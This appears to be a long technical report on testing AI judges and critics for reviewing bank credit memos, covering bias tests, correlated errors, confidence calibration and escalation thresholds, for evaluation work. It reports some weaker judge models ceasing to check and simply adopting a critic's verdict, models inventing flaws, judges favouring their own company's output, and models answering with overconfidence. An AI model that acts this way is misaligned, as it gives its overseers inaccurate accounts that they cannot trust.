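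Emotional tone and citations affect the newer judges at least as much as the older ones. On questions with a definite answer, padding and changes of tone cut the newer judges' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. Part of this drop may be legitimate, because an angry or tearful rewrite can also make an answer less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests the rewrites varied in quality.

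The citation result is also open to interpretation. The newer judges tended to turn against a better answer when it carried an invented citation, but some of these citations were absurd, and penalising an answer for them may be reasonable. One credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest. A bank that wants to know how a judge treats citations in a critique should test it with both real and false references to the accounts.

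Inexpensive judges can reintroduce old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The cheap judge that passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6 in *JEV-as-a-Judge* is of this type. At the median, the eight models cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges, but all of them had a position bias, of up to 24 points, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order of the answers. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the bias but doubles the cost. Giving the better answer an emotional tone did more damage, cutting a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

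All these tests compare two answers, but a judge of critiques often grades one finding at a time. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven somewhat older models on scoring single answers from 1 to 10. Adverse cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24. A note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 1.56 points. A note that the answer had been carefully revised added about 0.8. A bank can remove cues like these before grading by deleting the critic's name, earlier votes and any claim that the critic has double-checked its work.

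Xu and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside the model by comparing Llama's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for the same answer with and without a cue. Each type of cue shifted the activations along a few consistent directions. Adding such a shift while Llama read an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score close to normal. A random shift of equal size had less than a tenth of the effect. A simple detector built on these directions could often predict when Llama would mark an answer down unfairly, even on subjects not used to build it. The detector needs access to the model's activations, which companies with closed models do not normally give.

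### The wording of the rubric

An LLM judge told to decide whether a finding is "valid" may check whether the figures are right, whether the alleged fault exists, or whether the fault matters. A small change in the rubric's wording can change which of these it checks.

The measured benefit of a critic can depend on the prompt. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how much a critic helps a judge to grade computer code. The critic improved the judge's score by 14.0 percentage points with their main prompt and by 7.3 points with a simpler one, mostly because the judge did better on its own with the simpler prompt. Layout can also affect verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues rearranged the same text into different request formats, the decision models changed about 5% of their verdicts.

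The direct test is to write two or three versions of the rubric that mean the same thing and count how many verdicts change beyond those that change on repetition. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, use a different check for judges that give a score on each criterion and an overall score. They fit a statistical model that predicts the overall score from the criterion scores, and calculate:

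Unexplained part = √(1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in overall scores that the criterion scores explain. If it is 0.75, the other 0.25 is unexplained, and the overall score depends partly on something outside the rubric. In the paper's tests of four older judges, the unexplained share tended to be much larger than the judges' sensitivity to formatting. The paper attributes this more to the benchmark's design than to the judges.

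Feuer and colleagues also offer a method that adjusts scores so that a bias is unlikely to move them by more than a set amount. The guarantee applies only to the current batch of judgements and to biases no larger than those measured.

### When a judge checks and when it defers

A critique usually comes with a rationale, which a judge can either check or take on trust. Elasky and colleagues examined which of these judges do. One model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a copy of it acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge also graded answers without a critic for comparison. The researchers then had transcripts coded for whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so, and the critic's effect on the judge's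 F1 score (averaged over correct and incorrect answers).

| Critic and judge | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic | Change in F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% | +1.4 |
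| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% | −0.2 |

The first three judges kept checking when a critic was present, and the critic helped them, mainly by stopping them from approving wrong answers. The last two mostly stopped checking and summarised what the critic had said. Their changes in F1 were not statistically significant.

In those two pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could give the judge little help. Because both problems occurred together, and in only two pairs, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both before relying on such a system. Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the pairs where the critic helped, verdicts after a full debate matched those after a single critique 94% to 99% of the time.

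In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own score, so the judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability. That is useful for grading answers. But when the goal is to grade the critic, a judge that performs only as well as the critic may not notice where the critic is wrong.

To test for deference, an evaluator can give the judge each false finding twice, once as a bare claim and once with a long, confident rationale. The ferry critic's complaint could say only "interest cover is below 2.5", or it could set out the calculation with loan repayments wrongly included and call the breach unmistakable. A judge that checks the calculation will divide €9.6 million by €3.0 million and reject both versions. If the judge accepts many more of the elaborate versions, the bank can have it do the calculation from the accounts before it sees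 the rationale. In JudgeBiasBench, assertive wording overturned 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 68.4% of Prometheus's, which suggests that models differ greatly in how much they defer.

### Self-preference and invented flaws

Judges can favour text that resembles their own writing. Feuer and colleagues cite research in which models favoured their own output and that of related models. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mahmud's judges favoured their own companies' models, but those of Zubeldia and colleagues did not. But style alone can raise a score. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that having an LLM rewrite a research paper could significantly increase its scores from AI reviewers.

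An evaluator can measure self-preference with findings that people have labelled true or false. If a judge accepts 40% of false findings from other companies' critics and 50% from its own company's, its bias is 10 percentage points. Comparing overall acceptance rates without the labels is not enough, because one company's critic may be better.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that they used ChatGPT to judge reviews by Claude Opus, and that AI models think alike. King and Worthington also asked former editors which reviews they preferred, although Li doubts that the editors read the papers closely enough to judge. The editors' preferences are still the better evidence,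 because they do not depend on a model's judgment.

Models also invent or inflate flaws, partly because a request for faults implies that there are some. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026) had four LLMs review 200 articles that journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had published that year. Of the 800 reviews, 605 recommended major revision or rejection. Published articles do have weaknesses, so not all of these were false alarms. But one model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for 100%, so at least one of them misjudged many articles. The models were also unreliable at finding faults, despite their harshness. When the researchers planted one serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws.

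A judge with this habit may supply its own argument for a finding that has none. To test for it, an evaluator can attach vague or false findings to sound memos and require the judge to quote the evidence for each one it accepts.

### Shared errors and what they do to voting

Many evaluators use several judges and take a vote, assuming that one will catch what another misses. Wei and colleagues tested this assumption in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* in December 2026, using 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. They used up to eight LLM reviewers from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, and compared their reviews with the human reviews on record.

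Individually, the eight models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other people did. But their combined score was only as good as that of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. The eight reviews together still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

A standard formula explains how eight reviewers can be worth so few. Suppose that *n* reviewers are equally good, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *c*. Averaging their scores then reduces error as much as averaging this number of fully independent reviewers:

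Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If *c* is 0.1, eight reviewers are worth 4.7 independent ones. If *c* is 0.3, they are worth 2.6, and adding more reviewers can't bring the total above 3.3 (1/0.3). Eight models with a correlation of 0.3 would therefore do about as well as three people with a correlation of 0.1. These correlations are illustrative, but the result is close to what Wei and colleagues measured.

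The effect on a unanimous vote can be worse. Suppose three judges each accept 40% of false findings. If they err independently, only 6.4% of false findings will be accepted by all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they err on the same findings, 40% will be accepted by all three, and the bank will have paid for three judges but filtered out no more false findings than one would. The unanimous vote will also make those false findings look well supported.

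According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to people's. The researchers also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

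The study uses human opinion as the standard, so some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the models were right. Its main count of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only the models raised. A test set with known errors would avoid both difficulties.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using better models won't necessarily make a panel of judges more independent.

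*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three LLM judges on 84 grading errors that a decision model, Jev, had made with high confidence. Each judge repeated 80 or 81 of them. Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters were unanimous in only 10 of the 72 cases that had several raters. But in a similar sample from another decision model, the LLM judges also repeated most of the 12 errors on medical answers where the physicians had all agreed.

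The same problem arises if the judge shares a blind spot with the critic or the analyst. The analyst may omit the ferry company's guarantee, the critic may miss the omission, and the judge may rate the critique complete, all for the same reason. A judge from another model family reduces this risk but does not remove it, so a bank still needs people to check a sample of the cases where all the models agree.

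### A validation procedure

An evaluator can combine these tests into one procedure:

1. **Label real findings by hand.** Take findings from every critic under test and hide which critic wrote each one. Have two people decide separately whether each finding is real, and settle disagreements from the source documents. Aim for at least 200 true and 200 false findings.
2. **Send every finding to the judge twice.** The share of verdicts that change is the judge's random variation, and every later test needs it for comparison.
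3. **Change the order.** If the judge compares two critiques, swap them. If it grades single findings, shuffle the list of reference errors and swap the order of the permitted answers.
4. **Rewrite without changing the meaning.** Make longer, shorter, calmer and more emphatic versions of both true and false findings, and reword the rubric. Have a person confirm that the meaning survived.
5. **Plant false findings.** Change a figure in a true finding, or allege that a memo omits something it discloses. Give half of them a detailed and confident rationale.
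6. **Run a judge from another family on the same findings.** Compare both judges with the human labels, and count how often they make the same mistake.
7. **Record the model version and prompt, and repeat the tests after every update.**

Planted false findings may be easier to reject than a critic's own mistakes, so the judge's results on the two should stay separate.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies and lists several of the same precautions: random order, hidden authorship, controlled length and repeated judgements. LLM judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts in the studies that compared them, but agreement varied a lot between tasks. A judge that grades radiology summaries well therefore needs a new test before it grades credit memos.

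A new model version needs a test too. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), 20 models rated submissions to the same conference, and the correlation between a model's ratings and those of two human reviewers ranged from 0.13 to 0.53. The correlation for a third human reviewer was 0.25, which most of the models exceeded and a few fell below. If a provider replaces the model behind a judge, the critic's score can rise or fall even though the critic has not changed.

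### Correcting a measured rate

Once an evaluator knows how often a judge errs, it is possible to correct the judge's totals. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true findings and 40% of false ones, and reports that 73% of a critic's findings are valid. Let *p* be the share that is really true, *s* the rate at which the judge accepts true findings, *f* the rate at which it accepts false ones, and *r* the share it reports as valid. The judge's accepted findings are the true ones it accepts plus the false ones it accepts:

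r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.33 / 0.55, or 60%. With 100 findings, the figures are:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| Judge rejects | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge is right about 81 of the 100 findings, but it overstates the critic's accuracy by 13 points. It also understates the differences between critics. If 80% of a second critic's findings are true, the judge will report 84%, so a real gap of 20 points looks like 11.

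The formula assumes that the human labels used to measure *s* and *f* are right. It also assumes that the judge accepts true and false findings at the same rates in the new batch as in the test, which fails if the new findings are subtler, the memos concern a different industry or the provider has updated the model. The rates must also be the same for every critic. If the judge accepts 50% of the false findings from its own company's critic, it will accept 77% of that critic's findings when only 60% are true, and the formula with *f* at 40% will give 67%. Measuring *s* and *f* separately for each critic avoids this. *s* also has to be well above *f*, because dividing by a small difference magnifies errors in the other figures. A result below 0% or above 100% means that an assumption has failed or the sample is too small.

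A small sample of false findings makes the corrected accuracy imprecise. If the 40% comes from 50 false findings, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, and the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 67%. With 200 false findings, the range for corrected accuracy narrows to between 54% and 64%. Uncertainty in *s* and *r* widens both accuracy ranges.

The correction applies to the total and cannot identify which findings are false. Of the 73 findings the judge accepts, 16 (22%) are false, so a bank that escalates a case because the judge has accepted a serious finding still risks acting on a false one each time. Human labels are also still needed. Feuer and colleagues cite research showing that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, corrections of this kind can at best halve the number of labels required.

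## Finding out what a stated confidence is worth

The ferry critic gave its verdict a confidence of 95%. To decide how much to rely on that number, the bank needs to know exactly what the 95% refers to and how often the critic is right when it gives that figure.

### Confidence in what

A single review can produce several confidences. For the ferry memo they might be:

| Whose confidence | In what | Stated |
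|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The bank should approve the loan | 85% |
| Critic | The memo is flawed | 95% |
| Critic | The growth rate is wrong | 94% |
| Critic | The growth-rate error, if real, would change the loan decision | 10% |
| Critic | Interest cover is below the minimum | 60% |

Suppose the bank escalates any serious finding stated at 90% confidence or more, but its software stores only the critic's confidence in the verdict. The bank then treats the false complaint about interest cover as a 95% finding and sends it to a credit officer, although the critic gave that complaint only 60%. The error can be larger in a long critique. If a critic makes ten findings, each with an independent 30% chance of being real, then each finding is probably false, but the critic can be almost certain that the memo is flawed, because the chance that at least one finding is real is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

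Confidence that a fault exists also doesn't measure how likely the fault is to matter. The critic is 94% sure of the growth rate error, but such an error has only a 10% chance of being decisive, so the chance that it is both real and decisive is 0.94 × 0.10, or about 9%. The critic's stated confidence also doesn't account for the missing guarantee, because the critic never identified that problem.

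The analyst's confidence can't substitute for the critic's either, even if one model does both jobs. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Google's Gemma stated a confidence in its answers and later judged whether each answer was correct. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well. Gemma's later judgments were much too lenient, accepting 68% of the wrong answers as correct.

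### Four ways to measure it

Suppose a critic states 90% confidence in each of 200 findings. If it were well calibrated, about 180 would be real, but people who check them confirm only 120. The critic was right 60% of the time, 30 points below its stated confidence. Bad luck can't explain a gap that large, because the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure is about 53% to 67%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. The evaluator groups the findings into bins by stated confidence, often ten of equal width, and calculates:

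ECE = sum over all bins of (findings in bin / all findings) × |share that are real − average stated confidence|

If the same critic also stated 60% for another 100 findings and 55 of those were real, its ECE would be (200/300) × 30 + (100/300) × 5, or 21.7 points. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish an overconfident critic from an underconfident one. It also depends on the choice of bins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 for one measure of confidence with 15 bins and 0.034 for the same data with ten.

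The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a real finding and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the finding is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. For the 200 findings stated at 90%, of which 120 were correct, the score is (120 × 0.1² + 80 × 0.9²) / 200, or 0.33. The critic would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% every time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated guesser, despite reasonable accuracy.

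AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures sorting. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real finding has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the real finding has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one real and one false finding

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every real finding ranks above every false one.

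### Calibrated but useless for sorting

Each of the four critics below makes 200 findings, of which 120 are real. A and B each state the same confidence for all their findings. C and D each use two confidence levels, and for each of them, 90 of the 100 findings at the higher level are real, compared with 30 of the 100 at the lower level.

| Critic | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
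|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for everything | 30 points | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% for everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% or 90% | 34.5 points | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| D | 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

B has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help a credit officer choose which findings to check. C has the worst calibration of the four but is much more useful, because the bank only has to read its 99% as 90% and its 90% as 30%. This correction, known as recalibration, turns C into D. It can also turn A into B, but it can't turn B into D.

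A model can have a low calibration error on a hard task without being able to tell which of its answers are right. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove results in theoretical computer science and to state a confidence in each proof. At one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of 2.0%, but the benchmark's verifier accepted only 2.3% of its proofs. A model could get an error that low by giving every proof a confidence near 2%.

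Training can also improve calibration without making stated confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. They trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalised miscalibration. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model kept using the same few values and only changed how often it used each.

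Recalibration works best with labelled cases of the kind the bank reviews. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections to LLM judges on one task and applied them to another, using 13 judges and eight tasks. One common correction did harm in 34% of these transfers. A simpler correction fitted to 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9%.

### Ways to obtain a confidence

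Asking the model for a number takes less compute than the other methods because it needs no extra runs, and it works with any model. The timing matters, however. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems was 0.50 when it gave the number before solving the problem and 0.79 when it gave it afterwards. A critic should therefore finish its analysis before it states a confidence.

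An evaluator can instead ask for words, such as "certain" or "mostly guessing", and assign a probability to each. A model's words and numbers can disagree. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a numerical confidence, a verbal label, and a choice between answering and passing, where a wrong answer lost two points and a right answer gained one. The numbers had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the choices. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet passed on 27% of those.

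Before a model writes a word, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, so an evaluator can compare the probabilities of "valid" and "invalid". Decision models such as Jev return these label probabilities by design, but many LLM providers hide them. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that no Claude model exposed them as of March 2026, and that OpenAI's reasoning models did so only with reasoning switched off. Label probabilities can also be uninformative. When GPT-4.1 mini judged claims in a structured format, at least 99.4% of its label probabilities were above 0.999. On a set of news summaries, their AUROC was 0.37, so wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher probabilities than right ones.

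Agreement across repeated runs requires no access to the model's internals. If eight runs out of ten give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement with stated confidence for three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Source of confidence | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities, law and business |
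|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated number, averaged over eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement among eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining the two signals over two runs beat either of them over eight. Agreement came out ahead in Ghosh and colleagues' study, though. Agreement among ten runs had a better Brier score than their small models' recalibrated verbal labels (0.147 against 0.171). The labels had a better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but they stayed close to the average accuracy and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. The models in the two studies differ in size and in how they reason, so neither result settles which method suits a particular critic.

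Calibration error can even change in opposite directions depending on how confidence is measured. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured confidence before and after a user tried to persuade the model. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while the ECE based on the likelihood of its answer rose from 0.23 to 0.41. An audit record of "confidence: 0.9" is therefore incomplete without the method and the prompt.

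### When repeated runs agree on a mistake

As the number of runs grows, the share that agree on an answer approaches the probability that the model will give that answer, which may be far from the probability that the answer is true. If the ferry critic always counts loan repayments as interest, it will calculate an interest cover of 2.4 in all ten runs, and the finding will be false despite 100% agreement. Majority voting did not help Mahmud's hardware reviewers for the same reason.

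Agreement between different models can fail in the same way. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), models checked whether bibliographic references were genuine. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on 894 of 1,119 references, but both were wrong on 274 of those, mostly by rejecting genuine references. Their shared verdicts were right 69% of the time, compared with about 68% for Qwen alone, so DeepSeek's agreement barely raised the chance that Qwen was right.

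Checking a single run for contradictions has a similar limit. Qi and colleagues' method, VERDI, lowers its confidence when a judge's reasoning steps conflict with the verdict or its quotations don't appear in the source. On a fact-checking test, this exposed some errors that label probabilities had not revealed. But in 59% of the judge's errors, the reasoning largely supported the wrong verdict, so there was little contradiction to find.

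### The same model in three formats

An August 2026 experiment shows how much the format can matter. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave 450 short stories to Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. In a typical story, an object is in one of three boxes, the text rules out one or two of them, and a question asks whether the object is in a particular box. In 150 stories the evidence settled the question, and in 300 it did not. The model expressed its certainty in one of three ways:

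| Format | What counted as uncertain | Uncertain cases where the model expressed certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | Words such as "might" or "could" | 14% |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | 27% |
| Numeric, from 1 to 5 | Any score below 5 | 80% |

The numeric scoring counted even a 4 as uncertain, yet the model chose 5 in four cases out of five. Part of the difference between the numeric and verbal results may arise because the model gave its number without first writing an answer, so a 5 could reasonably mean high confidence that the story left the matter open. The verbal figure also leaves out 61 responses that only listed the possibilities or repeated the story.

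Mazzaccara and colleagues then found a small set of features (patterns of activity inside the model) that drive words like "might". Strengthening 20 of them corrected 32 of 34 verbal errors and 30 of 82 abstention errors, but only one of 241 numeric errors. In the numeric errors, the model already gave a 5 an average probability of 95%, so strengthening the features had little effect.

The experiment used one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the paper cites evidence that larger models and reasoning reduce overconfidence, so the 80% figure is not an estimate for a frontier critic. It is still a good reason to test a critic in more than one format before basing an escalation rule on its stated confidence.

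### Evidence on critics and judges

Most research on confidence still concerns answers to questions. Few 2026 studies test the confidence of critics or judges, and even fewer report separate calibration figures for a critic's findings, severity ratings and overall verdict.

Studies of AI peer review have compared how confident LLM and human reviewers say they are in whole reviews. In *PRAIB* (2026), LLM reviewers almost never rated their confidence at 1 or 2 out of 5, while human reviewers used the whole scale. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that most models stated higher confidence than people who reviewed the same papers, typically by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Neither comparison shows that the models are overconfident, because more confident reviewers might also be right more often.

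Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring confidence in a single finding, since each flag is a claim that one reference is wrong, which can be checked against a database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041, and GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.202. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 both stated a median confidence of 95% whether they were right or wrong. Their average confidence was less than one point higher when they were right, so no confidence threshold could pick out their bad flags for a person to check.

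*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of judges' stated confidence. GPT-6 Sol and five decision models judged whether each of 9,852 texts contained a particular kind of error, such as a claim that contradicts its source. GPT-6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points. It stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, which included 69% of its errors. Someone who rechecked only the verdicts below 90% would review about an eighth of all verdicts and miss more than two-thirds of the errors.

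Four of the decision models were less overconfident, by 4 to 12 points, but all five had AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.73. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%. Calibration figures from a fact-checking test are therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated even the same judge will be on credit memos.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

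A critic could state a well-calibrated 60% and still settle a case that it should have passed on. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models' decisions follow from the confidence they state. The researchers told ten models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost up to 100 points, and abstaining scored zero. The models had to state their confidence and either answer or abstain. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard general test), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

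If *c* is the model's confidence and *λ* is the penalty, answering is worth c − (1 − c) × λ points on average. That is above zero only if:

c > λ / (1 + λ)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the threshold rises to about 91%, and if it loses 100, to 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more was 67%. Answering with that confidence at a penalty of 10 has an expected loss of 2.6 points.

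The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini's decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time. Its stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, so greater certainty doesn't explain why it kept answering. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference to any of them. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

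The researchers also applied the rule in software, discarding each answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. At the high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised every model's score. GPT-5 mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, where a score is the average number of points divided by 1 + λ. But all ten scores were still negative, so abstaining from every question would have scored higher. The models were badly overconfident on this test, with ECEs of 0.47 to 0.85, and wrong answers stated at 95% or 99% confidence still passed the rule. Software can decide when to abstain if the model fails to, but it needs better-calibrated confidence to do so well.

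## When escalation is worth its cost, and how models decide in practice

Even with perfectly calibrated confidence, a bank needs to know what a mistake and a review would each cost before it can decide whether to escalate. A 70% chance of being right may be enough for a complaint about formatting but far too low for a large loan.

### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability that the critic's verdict is right, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If the bank settles the case without a review, it pays *L* only when the verdict is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it escalates, it pays *c* either way. Escalation is cheaper when:

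(1 − p) × L > c

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives:

p < 1 − c / L

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold. If a review costs $50 and a wrong decision costs $200, the threshold is 1 − 50/200, or 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other, provided the confidences are calibrated. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits the rule to Chow, who in 1970 studied classifiers that may decline to answer. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, Chow's classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

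A miscalibrated confidence costs the bank money when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. Here are two such cases at the same costs:

| True chance of being right | Stated confidence | What the bank does | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | Escalates | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| 60% | 90% | Settles | $80 | $50 | $30 |

The loss on a misrouted case is *L* times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. With *L* at $200, the underconfident verdict costs the bank $10 (5 points) and the overconfident one costs $30 (15 points). A critic that states 99% confidence when it is right 85% of the time costs nothing here, because the bank would settle the case at either figure. A bank should therefore recalibrate the part of the confidence scale near its threshold first.

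A constant bias in a critic's probabilities shifts the effective escalation threshold by the same amount. If a critic overstates every probability by 15 points, a bank that escalates when the stated probability is below 75% escalates only when the true probability is below 60%.

The rule also implies that some verdicts are never worth escalating. A yes-or-no verdict with less than a 50% chance of being right should be reversed, which raises its chance above 50%, so an escalation threshold below 50% has no effect. If both kinds of wrong verdict cost the same, and that cost is less than the cost of two reviews, the bank should settle every case without escalating.

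### Reviewers who make mistakes

Credit officers are sometimes wrong too. If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, escalating costs c + (1 − q) × L, and the threshold becomes:

p < q − c / L

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this version for a small model that can pass work to a stronger one. If the reviewer errs 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 0.95 − 0.25, or 70%. Each review now has an expected cost of $60, so both misrouted cases in the table lose $20.

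Shaikh's formula uses the same *q* for every case, which is probably too generous. The memos that confuse a critic may also confuse people, and the people in Park and colleagues' experiment caught only 39% of omissions. If a credit officer is right on 80% of the cases ranked highest for review, the threshold for those cases is 55%. If the officer just adopts the critic's verdict, *q* equals *p* and the money spent on review is wasted. A bank should measure *q* on the cases it escalates.

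The cost of an unnecessary referral, *c*, includes more than an hour of an officer's salary. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a shadow price, meaning the value of the scarce review time the referral uses up. If the 75% threshold sends credit officers more memos than they can read, the bank can raise *c* until the queue is manageable. At $80, the threshold falls to 60%.

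Their scoring rule gives a model one point for a right answer, takes away *L* points for a wrong one, and takes away *R* points for refusing a question it could have answered. The model should answer when:

p ≥ (L − R) / (1 + L)

If *R* is zero, this is the rule Wang and colleagues used. With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, deducting two points for a refusal lowers the threshold from 91% to 73%. A test that does not penalise refusal will therefore favour a more cautious critic than a bank with busy officers would want.

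### Serious but unlikely faults

The same rule covers escalation from alarm. Let *r* be the probability that a memo contains a particular serious fault, and *L* the loss that a review would prevent if it does. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of r × L, so the bank should escalate when:

r > c / L

Since 1 − r is the chance that ignoring the alarm would be right, this is the first formula rearranged. If escalating costs $50 and a missed fault costs $200, the bank should escalate any fault with more than a 25% chance of being real. If the missed fault would cost $10,000, the threshold drops to 0.5%. A critic that estimates a 5% chance of an undisclosed guarantee would then be right to escalate, even though 19 out of 20 such escalations will find nothing.

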